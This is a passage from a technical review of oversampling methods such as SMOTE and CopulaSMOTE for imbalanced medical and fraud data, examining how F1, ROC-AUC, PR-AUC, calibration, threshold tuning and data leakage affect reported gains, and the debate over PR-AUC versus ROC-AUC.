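The normalizing flow provides a second check because it starts from continuous noise, so it would also tend to produce in-between values for yes-or-no answers. With four of the classifiers, its F1 was only 0.25 to 0.29, but its ROC-AUC was at least as high as SMOTE's. We would expect this if the classifiers learned to distinguish the synthetic people from the real ones and ranked the real ones much as before. With logistic regression, which can't do this, F1 was 0.425 and ROC-AUC fell to 0.797. Aich and colleagues attribute the flow's low F1 to the difficulty of fitting it to a modest number of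 positives. But each training half had more than 17,000 positives, and a poor fit alone would not explain why the flow had the highest ROC-AUC for three of the five classifiers.

The neural network fits the hypothesis less well. Its F1 with SMOTE was 0.422, so it apparently did not separate SMOTE's synthetic people from the real ones, although its low F1 with the flow suggests that it could separate the flow's. A neural network's scores change smoothly, which may make it less able than a tree to isolate a narrow band of values.

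Results from the study's smallest dataset, which covers 768 women of Pima heritage, are also weakly consistent with the idea. Its features include glucose and blood pressure, for which in-between values are ordinary. XGBoost's F1 was 0.634 with SMOTE, 0.633 with the flow and 0.644 with CopulaSMOTE. But 35% of the women had diabetes, so balancing should raise the scores much less anyway.

Oversampling with SMOTE-NC could test the hypothesis directly. In *Harnessing Mixed Features for Imbalance Data Oversampling*, Sakho, Malherbe and colleagues (2025) point out that SMOTE is meant for continuous features and that its inventors also proposed SMOTE-NC for mixed data. SMOTE-NC interpolates the continuous features but gives each categorical feature the most common value among the neighbours, so a synthetic person's blood pressure answer is always yes or no. Sakho and colleagues found in simulations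 that it can still combine answers that never occur together among real positives. If XGBoost's F1 rose to about 0.43 with SMOTE-NC, the fractions would probably explain most of the gap. The CopulaSMOTE study did not include SMOTE-NC, so all three of its interpolation methods worked on features they were not designed for.

### What the rise in F1 can be credited to

The study trained every classifier with synthetic cases of some kind, so its results can show whether CopulaSMOTE did better than SMOTE on a given metric, but not whether either did better than training on the original data. Other work on the same survey gives reason to doubt that either did. *The Ceiling Is in the Channel* (Chowdhury, Jahan and colleagues, 2026) reports a ROC-AUC of 0.83 for gradient boosting without synthetic data, and *Tipping the Balance* reports the same value for a neural network without resampling.

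It also doesn't tune thresholds, so all the F1 values come from the default of 0.5, at which some methods leave a classifier flagging far too few people. CopulaSMOTE's five F1 values lie between 0.426 and 0.446, while SMOTE's range from 0.285 to 0.443. The narrow range may only mean that CopulaSMOTE makes 0.5 a reasonable threshold for every classifier. That is useful to someone who can't change the threshold, but tuning it on validation data would have the same effect without any synthetic records.

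Tuning the thresholds could well reverse XGBoost's F1 result. XGBoost has a higher ROC-AUC, a higher PR-AUC and better precision near the top of the list when trained with SMOTE than with CopulaSMOTE. Neither area determines the best possible F1, so the reversal isn't certain. But logistic regression reached an F1 of 0.443 with a slightly lower ROC-AUC, and XGBoost with SMOTE would probably get at least close to that, in which case CopulaSMOTE's F1 of 0.436 would be no improvement.

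The neural network results are the strongest evidence that CopulaSMOTE produces better synthetic data. ROC-AUC rose from 0.789 with SMOTE to 0.808 with CopulaSMOTE, which a threshold shift can't produce, and CopulaSMOTE also gave a higher PR-AUC than all three interpolation methods. But the flow did better on both measures, with a ROC-AUC of 0.822 and a PR-AUC of 0.410 against CopulaSMOTE's 0.368. CopulaSMOTE may simply have damaged the ranking less than SMOTE did, without adding anything useful.

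Aich and colleagues also conclude that their method becomes more effective as the number of positives and features grows, because nearly all its significant results came from the CDC survey. It had one significant win in 60 comparisons on the Pima data, with a *p*-value of 0.049, and none on a third dataset of 947 Iraqi patients. But a large test set also makes small differences easier to detect. A ROC-AUC difference of 0.002 was enough for significance on the CDC data, whereas scores on the Pima data typically varied between tests by about ten times that much. The three datasets also differ in prevalence and in their share of yes-or-no features, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of size.

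### The recommendation for screening

Aich and colleagues recommend CopulaSMOTE as a practical tool for screening tasks that prioritise recall, but do not present it as a general replacement for other methods. At the default threshold, gradient boosting would miss 32 of 139 cases with CopulaSMOTE and 77 with SMOTE. But any of the classifiers can reach the same 77% recall if its threshold is low enough. To support the recommendation, the study would have to show that CopulaSMOTE raises fewer false alarms at the same recall, or finds more cases among the same number of people flagged.

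Judging by the ROC-AUCs, CopulaSMOTE with gradient boosting might raise very slightly fewer false alarms than SMOTE at the same recall, and the flow would do slightly better. With XGBoost, CopulaSMOTE would on average raise more false alarms at the same recall. A programme that adopted XGBoost with CopulaSMOTE for its higher F1 would get a worse ranking, along with a change in threshold that it could have made itself.

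This survey is also a poor test of a screening tool because it records whether people say they have diabetes, which most can only know from a diagnosis, whereas screening is meant to find people who don't know. Aich and colleagues cite a CDC estimate that more than one in five American adults with diabetes is undiagnosed. At that rate, for every 139 people who report the disease, about 35 others have it without knowing, and the survey counts them as negatives. Some of the 234 false alarms may therefore be people a screening programme wants to find. Classifiers may also have learned to recognise signs of having been diagnosed, such as regular contact with doctors, which would be of little help in finding people who have had none. Blood tests on a sample of the people flagged and not flagged would show how many undiagnosed cases each classifier finds, which F1, ROC-AUC and PR-AUC calculated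 from this survey cannot show.

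## What comparisons of oversampling with simpler remedies found

The CopulaSMOTE study compared oversampling methods only with one another. Showing whether oversampling is worthwhile requires comparing it with simpler options, such as training on the original data, weighting the classes or tuning the threshold. Studies that did so found almost every combination of changes in F1, ROC-AUC and PR-AUC. The table gives an example of each pattern, with changes measured relative to training on the original data.

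| Source | Comparison | F1 | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassanat and colleagues | 91 oversampling methods, median change | +0.06 | −0.0002 | −0.0026 |
| *RUBRIC* | SMOTE, online payment fraud | 0.656 to 0.381 | 0.960 to 0.962 | 0.630 to 0.634 |
| *Tipping the Balance* | Undersampling, low blood sugar in intensive care | not reported | 0.88 to 0.91 | 0.22 to 0.19 |
| *Tipping the Balance* | SMOTE, self-reported diabetes | not reported | 0.83 to 0.80 | 0.42 to 0.37 |
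| *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail* | SMOTE and a tuned threshold, card fraud, gradient boosting | 0.589 to 0.842 | 0.791 to 0.972 | 0.534 to 0.792 |

Undersampling balances the classes by discarding negatives at random instead of adding positives.

### F1 rises while both areas stay flat

Hassanat and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. They set aside 30% of each dataset for testing, oversampled only the rest, and trained logistic regression and two gradient-boosting programs, XGBoost and LightGBM. They compared these models with three simple alternatives: training on the original data, using class weights, and training on the original data with a threshold tuned for F1. The size of oversampling's effect depends on which results they pool.

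| Pool | F1 | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC | Share with worse probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 614 combinations | +0.06 | −0.0002 | −0.0026 | not given |
| Five real datasets | +0.139 | not given | −0.005 | 90% |
| The five real datasets, XGBoost only | +0.0007 | 0.0000 | −0.0004 | 65% |

The changes are medians. The 90% is the change in the Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a positive, 0 for a negative). The 65% is the change in calibration error.

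In the first two pools, F1 rises and PR-AUC barely moves, as they would after a threshold shift. With XGBoost, F1 doesn't rise either. Hassanat and colleagues describe the 614 combinations as covering every dataset and classifier, but their breakdown lists nearly 1,500 results, so the pool must leave many out. The pool probably consists mostly of logistic regression, so the typical gain of 0.06 may not apply to boosted trees.

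A rise in F1 over the original data doesn't show that oversampling is needed, since a tuned threshold or class weights might do as well. The same breakdown gives the share of methods that beat the best of the three alternatives on F1. Added up over the five real datasets, the results are:

| Classifier | Better F1 than the best simple alternative | Worse calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 20% | 93% |
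| XGBoost | 21% | 65% |
| LightGBM | 14% | 58% |

The wins were mostly tiny. For each of 17 combinations of dataset and classifier, Hassanat and colleagues also tested whether the best-scoring oversampling method was significantly better than the best simple alternative. It was not in any of the 17, even though choosing the method by its test score favours oversampling.

In the Framingham heart study data, with 3,658 people, the best method's gain with logistic regression was 0.001 (95% confidence interval −0.017 to 0.018), which leaves little room for a useful improvement. But the lung surgery data covered only 470 patients, and the interval ran from −0.045 to 0.194, so the data can't rule out a large benefit.

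On data from 12,669 traffic accidents, none of 87 methods beat a tuned threshold with XGBoost or LightGBM. Calibration got worse for only 23 of the methods with XGBoost and 17 with LightGBM, so oversampling seems to have barely changed the scores of real accidents. This may help to explain why boosted trees gained so little. Many of the 104 features are yes-or-no columns, so the trees may have identified synthetic accidents by their fractional values in those columns, as XGBoost may have done with SMOTE on the CDC survey.

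### F1 falls while both areas stay flat

*RUBRIC* proposes a filter that keeps only the most useful synthetic positives, but it also compares plain SMOTE with no oversampling. On IEEE-CIS, a public dataset of online payments, SMOTE lowered the average F1 of 21 classifiers from 0.656 to 0.381. Average recall rose from 0.723 to 0.823, so the classifiers must have lost much of their precision. ROC-AUC and PR-AUC both rose by less than 0.005.

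The average combines very different results for different types of classifier. With SMOTE, linear models such as logistic regression had a mean F1 of 0.066 and a mean recall of 0.911, which implies that about 3% of the payments they flagged were fraudulent. XGBoost and LightGBM had a mean F1 of 0.794 with SMOTE and 0.805 without it.

This looks like the effect of a threshold that is far too low, which is what balancing very rare positives and keeping the default of 0.5 would produce. The paper reports tuning each threshold for F1 on validation data, but its results are hard to reconcile with that. On a second dataset, the card payments discussed earlier, a linear support vector machine trained with SMOTE had a PR-AUC of 0.721 but an F1 of 0.076. If no threshold could give an F1 above 0.076, the PR-AUC would have to be below 0.1, so a much better threshold must have existed, and tuning should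 have come close to it.

The threshold in that case was 0.38. Tuning could plausibly give that value if the validation data had also been balanced, because the best F1 would then be high and the best threshold not far below 0.5. According to the paper, only the training data received synthetic cases, so this explanation is a guess. Whatever the cause, the low F1 is a poor guide to how well the model ranked the payments.

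The two fraud datasets also have nearly identical results. SMOTE lowered F1 from 0.657 to 0.383 on one and from 0.656 to 0.381 on the other, and the averages for ROC-AUC, PR-AUC and recall agree to within 0.005. Such close agreement would be surprising for datasets with different features and prevalence, so it would be unwise to count the two results as independent confirmations.

### When the ranking changes

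The clearest evidence of changed rankings comes from *Tipping the Balance*, which covers ten clinical prediction tasks and 15 models. Each model was trained four times: once on the original data and once on each of three versions balanced by copying positives, SMOTE or undersampling. All tests used the original class proportions.

That makes 45 comparisons with the original data. To two decimals, PR-AUC fell in 35 of them and stayed the same in the other ten. ROC-AUC rose in only one.

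The exception was a random forest that predicted whether an intensive-care patient's next blood-glucose reading would be low. Of about 3.7 million readings, 1.85% were low. Undersampling raised ROC-AUC from 0.88 to 0.91 but lowered PR-AUC from 0.22 to 0.19, so the precision-recall curves must cross, as they do for models A and B. Undersampling most likely moved some low-ranked positives up the list but also put more false alarms near the top.

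The study suggests that undersampling changed how the trees split the data by making the negatives less dominant. Tied scores may also have contributed. When positives are this rare, a forest can give a score of zero to many of them and to a huge number of negatives, and ROC-AUC counts each tied positive-negative pair as half right. Trees trained on balanced data give more cases a score above zero, which breaks the ties. But balancing this dataset means discarding about 98% of the negatives, and with them much of the information about which negatives resemble positives. Counting the zero scores before and after undersampling would test the tied-score explanation.

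When a neural network was trained to predict self-reported diabetes from the CDC survey, copying minority cases and undersampling each lowered ROC-AUC and PR-AUC by 0.01, while SMOTE lowered ROC-AUC from 0.83 to 0.80 and PR-AUC from 0.42 to 0.37. Of the three methods, only SMOTE creates synthetic people, so they are the likely cause of the additional loss. The result also strengthens the suspicion that CopulaSMOTE damaged its network's ranking less than SMOTE did, rather than improving it, although the two studies used different networks.

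SMOTE caused a larger loss in a task with 45,431 people, 4% of whom had undiagnosed diabetes. The model came from AutoGluon, which automatically trains and combines several classifiers. SMOTE lowered its ROC-AUC from 0.84 to 0.73 and its PR-AUC from 0.14 to 0.06, while undersampling left both unchanged. AutoGluon chooses among classifiers by testing them on part of the data it receives. If that data already contains synthetic positives, some test cases may be near-copies of training cases, and AutoGluon may favour classifiers that overfit. Undersampling would avoid this problem because it adds no synthetic cases. The study did not test this explanation.

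In *RUBRIC*, SMOTE lowered all three metrics on Santander, a dataset of bank customers. The classifiers' average F1 fell from 0.356 to 0.228, ROC-AUC from 0.822 to 0.718 and PR-AUC from 0.449 to 0.264. Recall hardly changed, so a simple trade of precision for recall can't explain the lower F1 here.

One summary figure in *Tipping the Balance* appears to be wrong. The text gives a pooled PR-AUC change of −0.03 for SMOTE and −0.1 for both copying and undersampling. These should be close to the median changes in the paper's results table, which are −0.03 for SMOTE but −0.01 for the other two methods. No model lost as much as 0.1 with any method, so −0.1 is probably a typo for −0.01. With that correction, SMOTE lowered PR-AUC the most, and copying and undersampling lowered it very little.

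### How far balancing inflates predicted risks

The most consistent finding in this literature is that rebalancing damages calibration. In 2022, van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that rebalancing made logistic regression models overestimate risk without ranking cases any better. *Tipping the Balance* recounts that this was true of copying cases, undersampling and SMOTE, and that changing the original model's threshold could give the same balance between sensitivity and specificity.

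Carriero and colleagues extended the simulations to other machine-learning methods, varying the sample size, the number of predictors and the prevalence. In every scenario, models trained without correction were calibrated at least as well as models trained with it. They illustrated the results with intensive-care records.

The odds formula gives the expected size of the overestimate. In the ideal case, balancing adds the logarithm of (1 − *p*)/*p* to every case's log-odds. The calibration intercept, a standard measure of how far the predicted log-odds must shift to match observed outcomes, should then be minus that logarithm. The results in *Tipping the Balance* can be used to check this prediction.

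| Task and model | Prevalence | Predicted intercept | Copying | Undersampling | SMOTE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, logistic regression | 11.1% | −2.08 | −2.08 | −2.12 | −2.05 |
| Self-reported diabetes, neural network | 13.9% | −1.82 | −1.71 | −1.83 | −1.47 |
| Undiagnosed diabetes, XGBoost | 4.0% | −3.18 | −3.27 | −3.42 | −1.81 |
| Death within 48 hours in intensive care, gradient boosting | 4.6% | −3.03 | −0.91 | −3.16 | −0.36 |

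Without balancing, all four models had intercepts between −0.20 and 0.05. For coronary artery disease, all three methods gave almost exactly the predicted shift. An intercept of −2.08 means that patients with a predicted risk of 50% have a real risk of about 11%.

Undersampling came close to the prediction in every row, but copying and SMOTE sometimes missed it with the tree-based models. With gradient boosting, copying shifted the scores by less than a third of the predicted amount. The trees may have given the copied patients high scores without raising the scores of new patients as much. SMOTE also fell well short of the prediction with both boosted models, perhaps because their trees could separate synthetic patients from real ones.

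These differences help explain the mixed results for F1. F1 at the default threshold can change a lot if balancing shifts all the scores by the predicted amount, but not if the scores of real cases hardly move.

The intercept describes the whole error only when the calibration slope is close to 1. For coronary artery disease, the slope was between 0.90 and 0.98 after balancing, but 0.62 for the neural network with SMOTE. That network's scores had become too spread out as well as too high, so dividing the odds by 6.18 would not have restored them.

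Across the study, the median increase in the Brier score was between 0.029 and 0.080, depending on the balancing method. One of the ten tasks, predicting cardiovascular death in people with prediabetes, is not a fair test. About 3% of the patients died, so predicting a 3% risk for everyone would give a Brier score of about 0.03. The model trained on the "original" data scored 0.201 and had an intercept of −3.30, close to what balancing would produce. It was probably trained with class weights, in which case the task compares balancing methods with one another.

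The study tested only full balancing. Its discussion suggests that a milder ratio might distort the probabilities less. The odds formula supports this, since doubling the number of positives should raise the log-odds by only 0.69.

### Where SMOTE did help

The strongest evidence in favour of oversampling comes from *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*, which applied the same four classifiers to 45 tasks. Compared with the original data and the default threshold, SMOTE with a tuned threshold raised mean F1 by 0.076, and tuning alone raised it by 0.059. The median gain was 0.026 for both, and each beat that baseline in 138 of 180 comparisons, so for a typical task SMOTE added nothing to the gain from tuning.

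The difference in the means came entirely from the neural network.

| Classifier | Gain in F1 from tuning alone | Gain from SMOTE and tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.044 | 0.005 | −0.039 |
| Random forest | 0.101 | 0.092 | −0.009 |
| Gradient boosting | 0.057 | 0.036 | −0.021 |
| Neural network | 0.035 | 0.170 | +0.135 |

Adding SMOTE made the average result worse than tuning alone for the other three classifiers. But the neural network's gain is too large to dismiss. Both versions had tuned thresholds, so a threshold shift can't explain the gain, and SMOTE probably improved the ranking.

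Early stopping may be part of the reason. It ends the network's training once results on a held-back part of the training data stop improving. Scikit-learn measures those results by accuracy, which is already near its maximum when positives are rare, so training on the original data may have ended too soon. Balanced data would remove that problem, but a different stopping rule might too. Class weights could not be tested on the network because the software did not support them. The study therefore doesn't show that synthetic cases were necessary.

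The choice of tasks may also have favoured SMOTE. Thirty of the 45 were artificial, and the 15 real ones came from three sources: handwritten digits, breast cancer and wine. Most of these features are continuous measurements, so the values SMOTE creates between two real cases are usually plausible. None of the tasks resembled the CDC survey, which has many yes-or-no answers.

The same study's results on card fraud also favor SMOTE. Gradient boosting did badly on the original data, with an F1 of 0.589 and a ROC-AUC of only 0.791. Tuning the threshold added 0.057 to F1. With SMOTE and tuning, F1 reached 0.842. ROC-AUC rose to 0.972 and PR-AUC to 0.792, so the ranking improved too.

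*RUBRIC* reports a similar improvement on the same data with the same type of gradient boosting. SMOTE raised the model's ROC-AUC from 0.835 to 0.973 and its PR-AUC from 0.634 to 0.841, even though the model without SMOTE already had class weights. LightGBM reached a ROC-AUC of 0.974 with class weights alone. Without them, its ROC-AUC was 0.500, no better than chance, so the paper discarded that version.

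These results suggest that some boosting programs can fail when positives are extremely rare, and that SMOTE can sometimes repair the failure. But on this dataset, the random forest trained on the original data without a tuned threshold had a higher F1 (0.861) than any model with SMOTE in *When Single-Dataset Conclusions Fail*. Adding SMOTE to the random forest lowered its F1 to 0.838 and its PR-AUC from 0.847 to 0.837, although it raised ROC-AUC from 0.973 to 0.979.

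In 2022, Elor and Averbuch-Elor found in *To SMOTE, or not to SMOTE?* that balancing improved the predictions of weak classifiers but not those of strong ones. The later results partly fit this division, though gradient boosting counts as a strong method and still needed help on the fraud data. The benefit seems to depend on whether a classifier has learned a good ranking from the original data, which one can check before adding any synthetic cases.

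Threshold tuning also has limits. In the 45 tasks, it raised F1 by an average of 0.120 with 15 to 40 negatives per positive and 0.045 with more than 100, but lowered it by 0.009 with fewer than five. The study suggests that tuning becomes unreliable at extreme imbalance because the validation data contain too few positives.

It also tested whether poor calibration predicts how much a model will gain from tuning, and found almost no relationship (correlation −0.087). This is consistent with the half-of-F1 rule, under which the best threshold can be far below 0.5 even for a perfectly calibrated model.

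### Oversampling before splitting the data

Some published gains from oversampling are much larger than any of these. One common cause is data leakage, in which information from the test cases reaches the classifier during training. This happens when researchers oversample the whole dataset before splitting it into training and test data.

Suppose plain copying has left six copies of each positive in a dataset, and a random 20% of the records then go into the test set. The chance that all five duplicates of a positive test record are also in the test set is 0.03%, so the classifier has almost certainly seen an identical record, with its label, during training.

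SMOTE causes a subtler form of leakage when it is applied before the data are split. Each synthetic case lies on a line between two real positives. If one of those positives ends up in the test set, a synthetic case in the training data can carry information about it. Roy (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of 99% Accuracy*, measured how often this happened in a dataset of 7,043 telephone customers, 26.5% of whom had cancelled their contracts. When SMOTE came before an 80/20 split, 36.6% of the synthetic training cases had at least one parent in the test set. The share expected by chance is 36%, since each of the two parents has a 20% probability of being in the test set.

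Roy trained ten classifiers with both orders of steps and repeated the experiment with 15 random splits.

| Method | Mean F1, split first | Mean F1, split last |
|---|---|---|
| SMOTE | 0.579 | 0.839 |
| Class weights | 0.570 | 0.572 |

With SMOTE, the wrong order raised F1 by 15.1 percentage points for logistic regression and by 30.2 for a neural network, with the other eight classifiers in between. The paper's headline figure of 13.1 points is lower because it averages these results with those for class weighting, which hardly changed. Class weighting creates no new cases, so it can't carry information from the test set into training.

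Leakage accounts for only part of the 26-point average gain. Applying SMOTE to the whole dataset also balances the test set and makes about 64% of its positives synthetic. When the data were split before oversampling, the classifiers had a recall of about 60% and a false positive rate of about 18%, averaged over both methods. At a prevalence of 50%, those rates would give an F1 of 0.68, so balancing the test set would by itself raise F1 about ten points above its true value. The other 16 points or so would come from leakage and from synthetic test cases that are easier to recognise than real ones.

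ROC-AUC supports this reading, because it doesn't depend on prevalence. It rose by an average of 5.4 points across the two methods when the steps were done in the wrong order, so a high ROC-AUC doesn't rule out this error. If the class-weighted models gained nothing, the models trained with SMOTE must have gained about 11 points.

Roy found the same contrast in data on 10,000 bank customers. Applying SMOTE before splitting the data inflated F1 by 30.5 points, while applying class weights before the split inflated it by 0.02. The remedy is to split the data first and oversample only the training part. In cross-validation, this means oversampling again in each round, after setting aside that round's test cases.

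### Balancing the test set

Oversampling the test set separately can create a false gain even after a correct split. No test data leaks into training, but precision and F1 no longer describe the population in which the classifier will be used.

Gradient boosting with CopulaSMOTE had a recall of about 0.77 and a false positive rate of about 0.27 on the CDC survey. Copying the positives in the test set until they made up half of it would leave both rates unchanged.

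| | Prevalence 13.9% | Prevalence 50% |
|---|---|---|
| True positives per 1,000 people | 107 | 385 |
| False alarms per 1,000 people | 232 | 135 |
| Precision | 0.32 | 0.74 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

F1 rises by 0.30 even though the classifier, threshold and ranking stay the same. A paper that compared a model tested on the original proportions with an oversampled model tested on balanced data would report this increase as a large improvement.

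Readers can sometimes detect the error from the published results. Precision *P*, recall *R* and the false positive rate *F* together determine the prevalence *p* of the test set:

*p* / (1 − *p*) = *P* *F* / ((1 − *P*) *R*)

A precision of 0.74, a recall of 0.77 and a false positive rate of 0.27 can occur together only if half the test cases were positive. If the paper describes a survey in which 13.9% of people have diabetes, the precision and F1 it reports do not apply to that survey.

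## Whether PR-AUC is the better summary when positives are rare

When rebalancing moves ROC-AUC and PR-AUC in opposite directions, as it did for the blood-glucose readings, a common rule is to go by PR-AUC because positives are rare. Several recent papers dispute this rule. Much of the disagreement is about what a summary of a classifier is for, but some is about checkable facts.

### The argument from precision

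People who use a classifier notice its precision. A fraud investigator who reviews flagged payments soon learns what share of them are fraudulent. The investigator never sees the unflagged legitimate payments, so the false positive rate means little in daily work.

ROC-AUC can also be fairly high when most flags are false. *Risk factors and prediction model for post-endoscopic lithotripsy infections* describes a model that predicts sepsis after an operation to break up stones. Of 914 patients, 32 developed sepsis. The model had a ROC-AUC of 0.794. At its chosen threshold, it found 84% of the cases, but its precision was 8.7%, so more than nine in ten flagged patients did not develop sepsis. The PR-AUC of 0.124 is a clearer warning of this.

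Many users also act only on the highest-scoring cases because they lack the time or money to check more. PR-AUC gives extra weight to errors among those cases.

Davis and Goadrich wrote in 2006 that with a large class skew, ROC curves "can present an overly optimistic view of an algorithm's performance". Saito and Rehmsmeier examined this in detail in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (2015), simulating a classifier on 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, then on 1,000 positives and 10,000 negatives. At a threshold with 50% recall and a false positive rate of 16%, it produced 160 false positives in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data. Precision fell from 76% to 24%, while the point on the ROC curve did not change.

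They also compared two simulated classifiers that both had a ROC-AUC of 0.8. The first ranked many positives at the very top and scattered the rest, while the second ranked most positives fairly high but mixed them with negatives. The first had the better precision-recall curve and the higher PR-AUC.

Saito and Rehmsmeier's real example was a search for microRNA genes in a worm genome, with a test set of 111 positives and 13,444 negatives. RNAmicro had the highest ROC-AUC of the tools tested, 0.886, but a PR-AUC of only 0.054. MiRFinder had a ROC-AUC of 0.772 and a PR-AUC of 0.106. Saito and Rehmsmeier describe every tool except MiRFinder as close to random in precision. But chance level here is 0.008, so RNAmicro's PR-AUC is more than six times what a random ranking would get. Its list would still disappoint a biologist because its precision is low.

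These observations are correct, but they support reporting precision more directly than PR-AUC. An investigator sees precision at one threshold, while PR-AUC averages it over all levels of recall, including many that nobody would choose. The point about the top of the list also depends on the task, since someone who must find nearly every positive cares about the positives ranked lowest.

### A defence based on oversampled classifiers

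In *Why ROC-AUC Is Misleading for Highly Imbalanced Data*, Imani, Joudaki and colleagues (2025) tested the question on classifiers trained with and without oversampling. They used three datasets: the card-fraud data discussed earlier, yeast proteins with 1.35% positives, and ozone measurements with about 3%. They trained logistic regression, random forest, XGBoost and CatBoost (another gradient-boosting program) on the original data and on versions oversampled with SMOTE, Borderline-SMOTE, SVM-SMOTE or ADASYN, which made 20 combinations per dataset.

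On the fraud data, ROC-AUC stayed between 0.930 and 0.976 while false alarms ranged from 5 to 6,595. PR-AUC varied more, from 0.67 to 0.84. Imani and colleagues conclude that ROC-AUC hides failures. Their main example is logistic regression, tested on 148 frauds and 85,295 legitimate payments.

| Training data | Frauds found | False alarms | ROC-AUC | PR-AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92 | 15 | 0.953 | 0.708 |
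| SMOTE | 130 | 2,019 | 0.968 | 0.705 |
| ADASYN | 132 | 6,595 | 0.968 | 0.711 |

Precision at the fixed threshold fell from 86% to 2%, but neither ROC-AUC nor PR-AUC reflected the drop. In the paper's summary, PR-AUC falls from 0.821 to 0.704 with SMOTE, but 0.821 is the random forest's value. For logistic regression, PR-AUC barely changed. The pattern was the same in the yeast data, where false alarms rose from 1 to 142 with ADASYN while PR-AUC stayed at 0.679. Neither area depends on the chosen threshold, so neither can reveal a problem that is mainly a badly placed threshold.

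The same difficulty affects the paper's statistical evidence. Imani and colleagues ranked the 20 combinations by each metric and used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the rankings agreed. τ is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The metrics included the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is the correlation between a classifier's flags and the true classes at one threshold.

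| Dataset | Agreement of ROC-AUC with MCC | Agreement of PR-AUC with MCC |
|---|---|---|
| Card fraud | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Yeast proteins | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Ozone | −0.25 | 0.64 |

PR-AUC agrees better with MCC than ROC-AUC does, although only barely on the yeast data. But MCC at a fixed threshold changes whenever oversampling shifts the scores, even if the ranking stays the same. A measure of ranking quality should disagree with MCC in those cases, so low agreement is weak evidence against ROC-AUC.

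Two of the paper's theoretical claims are also wrong. ROC-AUC compares only positives with negatives, but the paper says that comparisons between pairs of negatives overwhelm it. The paper also credits Davis and Goadrich with proving that PR-AUC is strictly more informative when positives are rare, which their theorems do not show.

In some of the results, PR-AUC and ROC-AUC rank the models differently. On the ozone data, SMOTE raised the random forest's PR-AUC from 0.211 to 0.362 but lowered its ROC-AUC from 0.882 to 0.863. Someone who could follow up only the strongest warnings might reasonably prefer the SMOTE version, though the test set had only 17 positives. Imani and colleagues recommend MCC and F2 as the main metrics, with PR-AUC in a supporting role.

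### Where the errors lie, rather than how rare positives are

McDermott and colleagues reject the rule that PR-AUC is better when positives are rare, because ROC-AUC and PR-AUC weight ranking errors differently and rarity alone does not determine which errors matter. They recommend PR-AUC when it is important to avoid false alarms and only the top of the list will be used, as when chemists pick a few molecules for costly experiments. They recommend ROC-AUC when it is important to avoid misses, as in early cancer screening, or when nobody yet knows how people will use the classifier.

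Their reasoning is stronger against PR-AUC than for ROC-AUC. If missed cancers matter most, errors among low-scoring positives deserve extra weight, but ROC-AUC weights all errors equally. Equal weighting also lets a single very low-ranked positive dominate the total, as it did for model A.

McDermott and colleagues used a large language model to help search more than 1.5 million papers for the claim that PR-AUC is better for imbalanced data. They found 424 papers that made it. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. Papers most often misattributed it to Davis and Goadrich, with 144 citations, though their remark concerned the curves, not the areas under them. The number of papers repeating the claim is therefore little evidence for it, although poor citation doesn't make it false.

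### Subgroups with different prevalence

McDermott and colleagues also argue that PR-AUC can be unfair. Their Theorem 3 applies to a population with two groups, where positives are much rarer in one group and the classifier is perfectly calibrated in that group. As prevalence in the rarer group approaches zero, the single correction that would raise PR-AUC most involves two people from the other group, with probability approaching 1. Calibrated scores in the rarer group must be low on average, so its members rank near the bottom of the list, where corrections add little to PR-AUC.

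The theorem is less informative about practice than it sounds. In a test set of fixed size, taking the limit eventually leaves the rarer group with no positives, and then neither ROC-AUC nor PR-AUC can reflect a better ranking within that group. The theorem also assumes perfect calibration, which McDermott and colleagues acknowledge is a strong assumption, and oversampled classifiers usually violate it. Evidence about realistic prevalences has to come from the experiments.

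McDermott and colleagues simulated two groups, one with 5% positives and the other with 1%, starting from a ROC-AUC of about 0.85. One procedure repeatedly corrected whichever error would raise the chosen metric most, for 50 steps. Another shuffled the scores slightly in 15 random ways at each of 25 steps and kept the best version. The two groups improved together when the target was ROC-AUC, but when it was PR-AUC, the 5% group improved much faster, and under the shuffling procedure the 1% group's ROC-AUC fell. The shuffling experiment used 100 people per group, so the 1% group had about one positive in each dataset, and its ROC-AUC depended almost entirely on where that person ranked. Averaging over 20 datasets reduced this noise, but the setting is still artificial.

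They then trained XGBoost on four datasets common in fairness research, covering income, reoffending, law students and intensive-care patients, with sex and race as the group attributes. For each dataset, they built many models that favoured one group or the other to different degrees. They tested whether a wider gap in ROC-AUC between the groups was more strongly associated with a high overall PR-AUC than with a high overall ROC-AUC.

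PR-AUC favoured the group with more positives where prevalence differed more between groups, but results were mixed where prevalence was similar. Across the eight combinations of dataset and attribute, the size of this effect rose with the difference in prevalence (rank correlation 0.905, *p* = 0.002). The effects were mild, and prevalence differed between groups by far less than the fivefold ratio in the simulations. The direction of the effect therefore has some support, but its size in practice remains uncertain.

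Whether the effect is a fault depends on the goal. A programme that wants to find the most positives with a fixed number of checks will mainly check the group where positives are common. A programme that must serve both groups equally should not choose models by overall PR-AUC, and would be wise to calculate its metrics separately for each group, whether it uses ROC-AUC or PR-AUC.

### Does rarity inflate ROC-AUC?

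Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, tested the claim that ROC-AUC is too optimistic when positives are rare. They simulated three classifiers on 10,000 cases. Negatives' scores followed a bell curve centred on 0, and positives' scores followed one centred on 0.5, 1 or 1.5, with higher centres for better classifiers. They ran each classifier with 1%, 10% and 50% positives, repeating every simulation 1,000 times.

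Each classifier's typical ROC-AUC stayed the same at all three ratios, at about 0.64, 0.76 and 0.86 as calculated from the bell curves, but PR-AUC changed drastically. For another simulated classifier, the same point on the ROC curve gave a precision of 0.87 with nine negatives per positive and 0.39 with 99. On this evidence, rarity does not inflate ROC-AUC. ROC-AUC measures how well the scores separate the classes, while precision also depends on how common positives are in a particular population.

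Saito and Rehmsmeier had also found that their ROC curves did not change with the number of negatives. They considered this a flaw, because the curves did not show that the classifier had become less useful. Richardson and colleagues consider it correct, because the classifier had not changed.

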